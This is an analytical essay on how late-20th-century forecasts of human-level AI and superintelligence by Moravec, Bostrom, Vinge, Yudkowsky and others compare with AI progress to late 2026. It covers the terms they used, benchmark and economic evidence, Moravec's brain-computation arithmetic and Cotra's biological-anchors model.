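# How well early predictions of transformative AI held up, and how to score them

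## The forecasters, their terms and the state of AI in late 2026

Between about 1988 and 2008, a small group of scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades and then surpass it. Some warned that this could end human control over the future, or end humanity. Few people outside the group took much notice. By the end of 2026, several of their predicted dates had passed or were near, and the heads of large technology companies were using the group's vocabulary. Scoring the forecasts requires establishing which event each writer had in mind and what would count as its arrival.

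### The forecasters

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of a brain and, in *Mind Children* (1988), treated intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. Vernor Vinge, who died in 2024, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, wrote science fiction and popularized the word "Singularity". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and music synthesizers, published long lists of predictions with specific dates. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, became known for proposing machines that would build things atom by atom, and thought of AI as a companion technology to these machines. Robin Hanson is an economist who works on prediction markets and long-run growth. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and made the risk of human extinction an academic subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky,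 a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave the goal its current name, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, he suggested it in 2001, when some researchers were planning a book and wanted a title that would separate their ambition from chess programs and spam filters. Yudkowsky took part in that discussion. It later emerged that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997, but no one had noticed.

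Several of the eight knew one another from the Extropian mailing list. The Extropians were a Californian movement of technological optimists, led by the English-born philosopher Max More, who looked forward to immortality, space travel and minds running on computers. McClellan (1995), who reported on them for the Observer in *The Tomorrow People*, found about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people reading the list, and an institute that consisted of a room upstairs in More's flat. He named Hanson as chief among the movement's thinkers. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also lists Bostrom, Drexler, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky among the notable members. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes Moravec's *Mind Children* and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* among the ten basic books on its reading list.

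The eight forecasters read each other's drafts and borrowed each other's numbers, so their forecasts are not independent. Vinge relied on Moravec's estimate of when computers would equal brains. When Yudkowsky was asked in 1998 how the necessary hardware could come so fast, he answered that Drexler had assured him it would.

Not all of the forecasters were worried. Moravec and Kurzweil welcomed the change, even though Moravec expected robots to replace us. Hanson mostly doubted that it would be sudden. According to Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Drexler thought superhuman machines threatened the human status quo but believed that people could confine them and use the results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. In the same essay, he also imagined a universe of "benevolent gods" and admitted that he might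 like to become one. Bostrom wrote about extinction from the early 2000s, and Legg wrote about both disaster and prosperity in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

Yudkowsky first promoted the Singularity and later warned against superhuman AI. In November 1996 he tried to recruit a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in a magazine interview, telling him that intelligence enhancement was far more powerful (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*). Two years later he said he believed in the Singularity because he thought he personally could bring it about. He is now the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He repeated that warning at a 2026 reunion debate of former Extropians, which Mindplex covered in *An extropian festival*, while others stressed the danger of failing to build AI. So "AI-risk writer" fits Bostrom and the later Yudkowsky well, Vinge and Legg partly,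 and the rest hardly at all. The worry is also much older than the group. Muehlhauser (2012) starts his timeline of it with Samuel Butler, who recommended in 1863 that people give up machine technology.

### What they were predicting

*Human-level AI* is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. Most people now call this AGI, and they disagree about how much "all" covers. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Vinge divided it into "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that speed alone could turn the weak form into the strong one, since a dog could think for a thousand years and might never reach one human insight.

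*Transformative AI*, a later term, means AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is defined by its effect, not by how the machine thinks. Such a system could in principle transform the economy while failing at things any child can do. A system could also match human intellect without being transformative, if it went unused for years.

The *intelligence explosion* is the claim that growth in machine intelligence leads to further growth. The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the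 last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Vinge complained that Good had recognized this runaway growth but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

Yudkowsky later put numbers on the idea. Suppose researchers double computer speed every two years, and the researchers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so speed goes to infinity within four years. Mathematicians call a point where a function goes to infinity a singularity. Hanson objected that history showed no such pattern. The human population had tripled since 1930 and many more engineers were designing chips, yet the doubling time of hardware had not shrunk to match.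 Yudkowsky replied that he had offered the sum to illustrate feedback, not as a technical argument, and that his real case rested on minds becoming better as well as faster. The open question is how strong the feedback is. The total time stays finite as long as each step is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. If every doubling cut the next step by only a third, the steps would add up to six years. But if the work grew harder as fast as the researchers sped up, every doubling would still take two years, and there would be no explosion.

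*Singularity* has the least settled meaning of these terms. Vinge used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives events and humans can no longer predict them. He thought it could happen in several ways, some without an artificial mind, such as people working through very intimate computer interfaces. The Extropians' FAQ first defined it differently, as the moment in history when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. By that definition, a singularity must happen at some point, but it need not involve superhuman minds.

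In September 1998 Hanson tried to settle what "Singularity" meant by having the list examine Vinge's version alone, but the attempt failed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge, whose replies Hanson forwarded, reduced his claim to two statements: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and progress after that point would be harder to understand than past advances. He left speed out of the definition. Asked for odds, he ranked a very abrupt takeoff as most likely and no Singularity at all as second, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, concluding that the word seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Bostrom found three claims in it (very fast change, superintelligence and unpredictability) and accepted the first two more readily than the third. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in biblical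 verse in which the Singularity "was known to many after their own prejudices".

Hanson's irritation was justified for grading purposes, because forecasters can seem to agree for thirty years when they have predicted different things. One might have expected a robot with a person's abilities, another might have expected the course of history to become impossible to predict, and a third might have expected faster economic growth.

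### Three readings of arrival

At the end of 2026, whether such a forecast counts as fulfilled depends on which of three standards one applies: high scores on broad tests, the ability to do nearly all human work, or a visibly transformed world.

AI systems are strongest on tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. It gave the games to about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve all of them. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserves the model's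 hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

The higher score received more coverage. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news outlets, including TNW, compared it with the 7.8% an earlier OpenAI model had scored in the standard setup. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. The foundation's researchers had expected that an AI might solve the games but would need many more moves than a person. With the richer setup, however, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still says it does not claim the model is AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic.

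The evaluation group METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by then. A 50% success rate is a generous standard, and an employer would want to know the figure for a higher rate. Huxiu reports that the task length for one frontier model drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises to 80%.

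In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the best-known open problem in mathematics. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, and credited it with crucial steps. He released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but someone must still check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained that day. A day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two bodies that maintain the software and its library, certified both the statement and the proof. The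 formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

If that certification stands, an AI has done the decisive part of what the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. That would be superhuman performance in one field, with a mathematician choosing the approach, whereas superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires such performance in practically every field.

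AI's ability to do work is harder to judge because no single test measures it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI use at the Wharton School, tried Anthropic's latest model on a range of tasks in November. He used the modest standard of being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which he pointed out leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, he describes the model reverse-engineering a small keyboard and writing six games for it at the first attempt, and concludes that it "almost" meets the standard. The simple errors have mostly gone, but the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

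The laboratories report that AI still has limits in their own research, the work they most want to automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) noted that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings and people supervise the work. AI can also perform poorly outside the laboratories. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that, under AI management, fell behind on the rent, approved leave uncritically and lost $62,000 in four months.

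OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nothing in these reports comes near that. But they show the share of work that machines can take on rising within months, so any verdict based on this definition will soon be out of date.

Meanwhile, the world looks much as it did. A new industrial revolution should show up in the growth of world output, the measure Hanson used in 1998. The signs so far are smaller and come earlier in the process. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026) reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (August 2026) found that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, unchanged from a year earlier. The evidence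 on jobs is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which heavy users of AI were more likely to be adding staff, but also an estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is 19% below what would be expected. The second finding deserves more attention, though it concerns a narrow age group and other causes may contribute.

Caporal (2026), in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, found that 437 of 515 large American companies cited AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta referred to AGI or superintelligence.

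Test results strongly support forecasts of human-level AI in the late 2020s. The case based on AI's ability to do real work is still unproven, and the state of the world does not yet provide any support for these forecasts.

### The quarrel over whether it is here

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, nevertheless wrote on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of Astra that he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. When a journalist asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. The agreement once included a provision triggered by AGI, but the companies have since replaced it with a fixed period,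 so claiming AGI now has fewer consequences. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes a similar loosening of the term as it spread from technical papers into general talk.

After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence and the singularity had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a persistent critic of current methods, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) adds that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. LeCun's example is a fair objection to the claim of superintelligence, which has to cover practically every field, but it is weaker against definitions limited to intellectual work.

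Other sceptics make only the narrower claim. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has criticised large language models for years, also disputed in September that Astra qualifies. Huxiu argues that the continuing dispute proves no machine has crossed the line, because a machine that had would have settled it. This does not follow, because people with incompatible definitions would go on disagreeing whatever the machines could do, as the Extropians did when they had no machine to assess.

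Opinion about the next few years is just as divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, published a paper on the pace of AI development in September 2026 with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Exame reported their remark that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028 ("Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study", September 2026).

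In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a far later median date for AGI, 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The institute asked its questions in April and May, before Astra and the Riemann proof. It defined AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Mollick's standard was lower, most experts at most computer tasks, and he judged that AI had almost met it. The quarter-century between the two answers comes partly from these different definitions and partly from disagreement about AI.

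## Forecasts based on computer power

In the 1990s nobody knew how to build a thinking machine, so nobody could estimate how long the work would take. Moravec instead estimated how much computing a brain does, plotted the falling price of computing, and read off the year when that much computing would become cheap. Bostrom used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing alongside a much higher one. Both published their calculations, so anyone can now check each step.

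### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he could compare it with programs that did the same job. The retina picks out edges and movement before it sends anything to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put its output at a million such detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

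1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS.

The multiplication is correct, but the ratio is imprecise. Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres. Even a full square centimetre of retina would occupy 0.05 cubic centimetres, making the brain only 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina has to be little more than half a centimetre across. This hardly affects the forecast, and such tolerance of error is the method's main attraction. In *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), he had pointed out that even a thousandfold error about the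 brain would move his date by only 20 years, because computers were improving a thousandfold in that time.

It is less clear that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also includes Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg noted that the retina is flat and highly regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare the two by number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. Sandberg mistakenly concluded from this that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, when a smaller ratio would make it too large. His second estimate was a hundred times Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons, each linked to 1% of the others, with 100 signals a second on every link, which makes 10¹⁶ operations a second.

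Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can produce two small neurons or one large one with the same resources. He accepted that the retina might be misleading, but said the error could be in either direction.

His other support came from chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But he gave no independent reason for that fraction, so the chess result is consistent with his estimate and does little to confirm it.

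Moravec based his date for human-like machines on the price trend in computing. He expected such machines to make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain". In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that computer power had doubled every two years up to the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, and was now doubling every year. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS to work with. Reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or just under 18 doublings. That would take until 2016 at one year per doubling, 2024 at 18 months, and 2033 at two years. Moravec wrote that this power would reach home computers "before 2030", which left some room for the trend to slow.

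### Was hardware the bottleneck?

This forecast about computers is also a forecast about AI only if inadequate hardware had been holding AI back, as Moravec thought. By his count, the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the computing power of an insect's brain, from 1960 to 1990, because spending on each machine fell as fast as computers improved. When that power began to double yearly in the 1990s, programs started to read text and recognize speech, and robots started to drive across the country.

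Many of Moravec's colleagues disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

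Hanson asked what Moravec thought drove progress. If it was the power of each researcher's machine, Hanson argued, the way to speed up AI was to fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers have 100 MIPS each, the power doubles every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS, so they succeed in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and give each a machine a hundred times as powerful, AI could come in year 14, provided ten people can make all the discoveries. Moravec did not believe they could, because many useful discoveries depend on luck, which improves with the number of attempts.

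Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Progress in chess, vision and speech had followed hardware, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computer speed, and worked instead on problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew. Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, added that the Fifth Generation project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and that little had come of it.

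Moravec conceded that intelligence needs terabytes of knowledge as well as speed, but maintained that computer power determined how fast AI progressed. He has turned out more right than his critics on this. Language models get their knowledge by training on huge quantities of text, so computing power has also become the means of acquiring knowledge. Duch was still right that speed is only a necessary condition, because somebody had to find a method that could use it.

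### Bostrom's range and his postscripts

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound. For the upper bound he counted the signals that pass between neurons across their connections, called synapses:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. The thousandfold gap between his bounds reflects two ways of imitating a brain. The higher figure covers a simulation of every neuron. The lower one assumes that programmers can replace blocks of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same job.

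The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes about six doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ takes about sixteen. Assuming doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom estimated that computers would reach the lower speed between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get such machines. He also warned that the trend had little predictive power beyond about 2012, after which forecasts had to consider what was physically possible.

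His case for the software was much weaker. He supposed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012, and called this "a wild guess". He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be short, because faster chips would speed up the machine's thinking and one machine could copy skills that another had learned.

Bostrom later added four postscripts. The first, in October 1998, reported a government order for a machine of 10 trillion operations a second, about what the trend predicted. In August 2000 he thought hardware was running ahead of schedule, because IBM planned a computer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second around 2005. By October 2005 the world's fastest machine, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, about a quarter of the speed he had expected but more than Moravec's figure for a brain.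 Bostrom noted in that month's postscript that there did not seem to have been any dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

The fourth postscript, from March 2008, changes how to score the whole paper. Bostrom had written in the abstract that the paper outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century. In the postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that all things considered he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%.

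So a scorer who records the paper as predicting "superintelligence by 2033" misreports it. The original text mostly supports Bostrom's clarification, though he wrote it ten years later and gave the probability he held in 2008, which may have been lower than the one he held in 1998. The paper's conclusion gives firm dates only for hardware, and it describes success with the software within 15 years only as "not implausible". A fair record would list a confident forecast about supercomputers, a guess about neuroscience, and a probability below half for superintelligence by 2033.

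### The machines that arrived

The supercomputer forecasts did very well. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at only 10 teraops (ten trillion operations a second) and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that before 2010. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 teraops, as Moravec reported that year. Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, within Bostrom's four-year window. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷ on the standard benchmark in June 2018, within Bostrom's window for the upper figure.

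The harder test is the cheap machine. Moravec's 1988 forecast was 10 teraops for $1,000 by 2030, and his 1998 forecast was ten times that for the same price, also before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in October 2022 at $1,599. Its rated speed is about 83 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

83 trillion ÷ 1.599 = about 52 trillion operations a second per $1,000.

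This is five times the 1988 target and about half the 1998 one. Adjusting for inflation closes most of the gap with the 1998 target. American consumer prices rose by about 80% between 1998 and 2022, so the card cost about $890 in 1998 dollars, and $1,000 in 1998 dollars bought about 93 trillion operations a second. In the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, the card exceeds 100 trillion operations a second. Moravec had extrapolated a price curve across 24 years and a factor of about 100,000, and he was almost exactly right.

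One large qualification is that Moravec had in mind a general-purpose computer, whereas a graphics card is very fast at one kind of work, performing the same simple operation on many numbers at once. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each doing 32 operations per cycle at 4 billion cycles a second, peaks at about 2 trillion operations a second, which is 50 times too slow. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the 1998 paper, noticed the assumption and suggested adding cheap specialized chips to an ordinary computer. Moravec replied that the advantage of such hardware might be fleeting, because general processors tended to catch up. In AI they have not caught up, and specialized chips do nearly all the work.

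The second qualification is that the graphics card has far less memory than Moravec thought a brain needed. His figure was 100 million megabytes, one for each MIPS, and he believed that this ratio held for both computers and nervous systems. The card has 24,000 megabytes, about one four-thousandth of that, so by his standards it is very fast but can hold only small programs.

### The cost of learning

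A home computer of 2022 could therefore run at roughly the speed Moravec estimated for the brain, but that speed did not give it a mind. The estimate covers the computing power needed to run an intellect that already exists. Developers also have to produce the intellect, which in modern AI they do through training, where a network adjusts itself over enormous numbers of examples.

At Moravec's rate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a human brain performs 10²³ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years of life. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about the same number, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but was nowhere near human level. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 200 times the brain's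 32-year total, or more than 6,000 years of computing at Moravec's rate.

Moravec expected robot makers to use large factory computers for training, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own. These would learn from big collections of examples, and the makers would then copy the results into every robot. This is a good description of how companies now produce AI models. But he left the factory's computing out of his calculation when he forecast the date, and he underestimated how much training would need. A factory computer a thousand times as powerful as the robot's, performing 10¹⁷ operations a second, would take six years to train GPT-4.

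Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. David Villa, another commentator, thought it would be worth the money just to prove it could be done, and that a little more money might then produce something cleverer than a person. Moravec answered that the project would cost hundreds of millions and that nobody in power saw enough value in it. His own remark about copying was a better answer, because once a supercomputer has trained one model, copies of it can work on as many computers as are available to run them.

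The sums involved are surprisingly close to Moravec's. Training GPT-4 in 100 days at full efficiency would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 23,000 times his estimate for a human brain. At his price of $1,000 per brain-equivalent, the hardware would cost $23 million. Actual training clusters cost far more, because data-centre chips are expensive and spend much of their time waiting for data, but companies paid for them anyway. Moravec had left out the cost of training, which would have made his date later, and had ruled out the heavy spending that brought AI sooner. He forecast the date of cheap hardware well, but these two mistakes partly cancelled out, which helps explain why that date fell in the same decade as today's AI.

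### Which year did Moravec predict?

Yudkowsky has a much lower opinion of the method. In 2021 he published a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010, because supercomputers will then match the brain's ten trillion operations a second. A character named Eliezer replies that AI doesn't require a fixed amount of computing. The better its builders understand intelligence, the less computing they need, so they could need less than the brain uses or might need vastly more. Nobody in 1988 knew how well the builders would understand intelligence, so a graph of computer power could not give a date.

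Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet no one would expect AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that it is just as silly to match brains and machines by how many operations they perform.

The first argument is sound, and the gap between GPT-3 and human ability supports it. The second is weaker, because engineers could supply 20 watts long before anyone built a computer and it did nothing for AI, whereas AI programs have improved as they used more computing power. One participant in the discussion of the dialogue tried to separate the effects of hardware and software in chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of a thousand. But reaching the standard of 2015 required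 newer software, because no practical amount of hardware would have brought the old programs up to it. Hardware can therefore explain most of the progress over a period even when the next advance depends on a new idea.

Other participants objected that Moravec had never predicted AI for 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted the passage in *Mind Children* that seemed to be the source of the claim. In it, Moravec wrote that if the price trend continued, supercomputers would have brain-level hardware before 2010 and personal computers would have it by 2030. Christiano took this to mean AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. He also asked which other method available in 1988 had done better. Others pointed to a heading on page 68, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028.

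The evidence against 2010 is strong. In his 2004 account, Moravec wrote that he had hoped in the 1970s for a supercomputer devoted to AI, but that by the mid-1980s, when he planned *Mind Children*, "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely". He therefore worked out when the power would be affordable. He did not expect AI researchers to get the $10 million machine of 2010. Three years after the book, in *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) still expected hardware to match the brain "in less than fifty years" and put robots that reason in the 2030s. The publisher's description of *Mind Children* also gives forty years.

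The meaning of "human equivalence" is harder to settle. One reader of page 68 took it to mean only the computing power of a personal computer, and noted that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038. But Moravec wrote that errors in his estimate of the brain would shift the arrival of "fully intelligent machines", so he seems to have used the same date for the hardware and the mind. The book's forecast is best recorded as human-level AI around 2028, with a margin of a decade or more.

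Yudkowsky suggested in the discussion that Moravec might have revised a failing forecast between 1988 and 1998. Moravec's history of his own estimates, with the book's figures for 1988, shows what he changed:

| Period | Brain, operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
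| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

The first two dates depended on spending that never happened. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold but kept the same date, because computer prices had fallen faster than he had assumed in 1988.

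Some of Moravec's defenders were too generous, because he did miss a date, though not the one Yudkowsky gave him. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued that in the 1998 paper Moravec predicted only that cheap hardware would let serious research begin in the 2020s, and did not say how long the research would take. That fits the paper but not Moravec's replies to his commentators. In the model he sent to Hanson, full AI arrives as soon as an ordinary workstation reaches the brain's speed, and in April 1998 he told Villa that he was content to spend his time "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". No system of 2020 was at human level on any of the three readings of arrival. Moravec was also inconsistent about the date, since in *Rise of the Robots*, written soon afterwards, he expected robot brains to "start rivaling human intelligence" by 2050.

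### Biological anchors

Yudkowsky's dialogue opens with Moravec, but its main target is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra rebuilt Moravec's method around a quantity missing from his forecast, the amount of computing needed to train a transformative AI, and asked in what year somebody would be able to afford it.

Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One anchor was all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn, from seconds to years, because longer tasks need more computing to learn. She then projected how much companies would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms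 would reduce the amount required. Computing power adjusted for better algorithms is called effective compute. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2053.

In his review, Alexander finds that the odd-looking parts of the model have held up. AI has improved since 2020 mainly because companies have built giant data centres, and Cotra's forecasts of both spending and prices were close. The choice of anchors mattered little because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out. Their average was near the most plausible anchor, which was based on a human brain learning tasks that take hours to days. But most people who make such forecasts now consider the 2050s late. Current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own to 2040 by 2022.

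The model went wrong by underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Tom Davidson's later version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a date of 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of both models with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithmic efficiency, which had tripled each year, while the models assumed it would grow 1.3-fold. Companies had also lengthened their training runs, which neither model allowed for.

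A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover it in nearly 22 years, by about 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in just under 12 years, by 2032. This estimate ignores the spread of the anchors and any change in the rates, but its dates are close to those from the full calculations. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

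Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimize for a system that nobody has yet built. She should have assumed faster progress, because later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without the adjustment, her figure would have been much too low. Using 1.7 instead of 1.3 in the rough sum brings the date forward only to about 2038.

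Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist called this a weakness, though his main complaint was that the model depended on computer prices continuing to fall. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made the more useful criticism that Cotra had treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single known number when she should have given it a range. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical forecast, and a range would have raised that chance.

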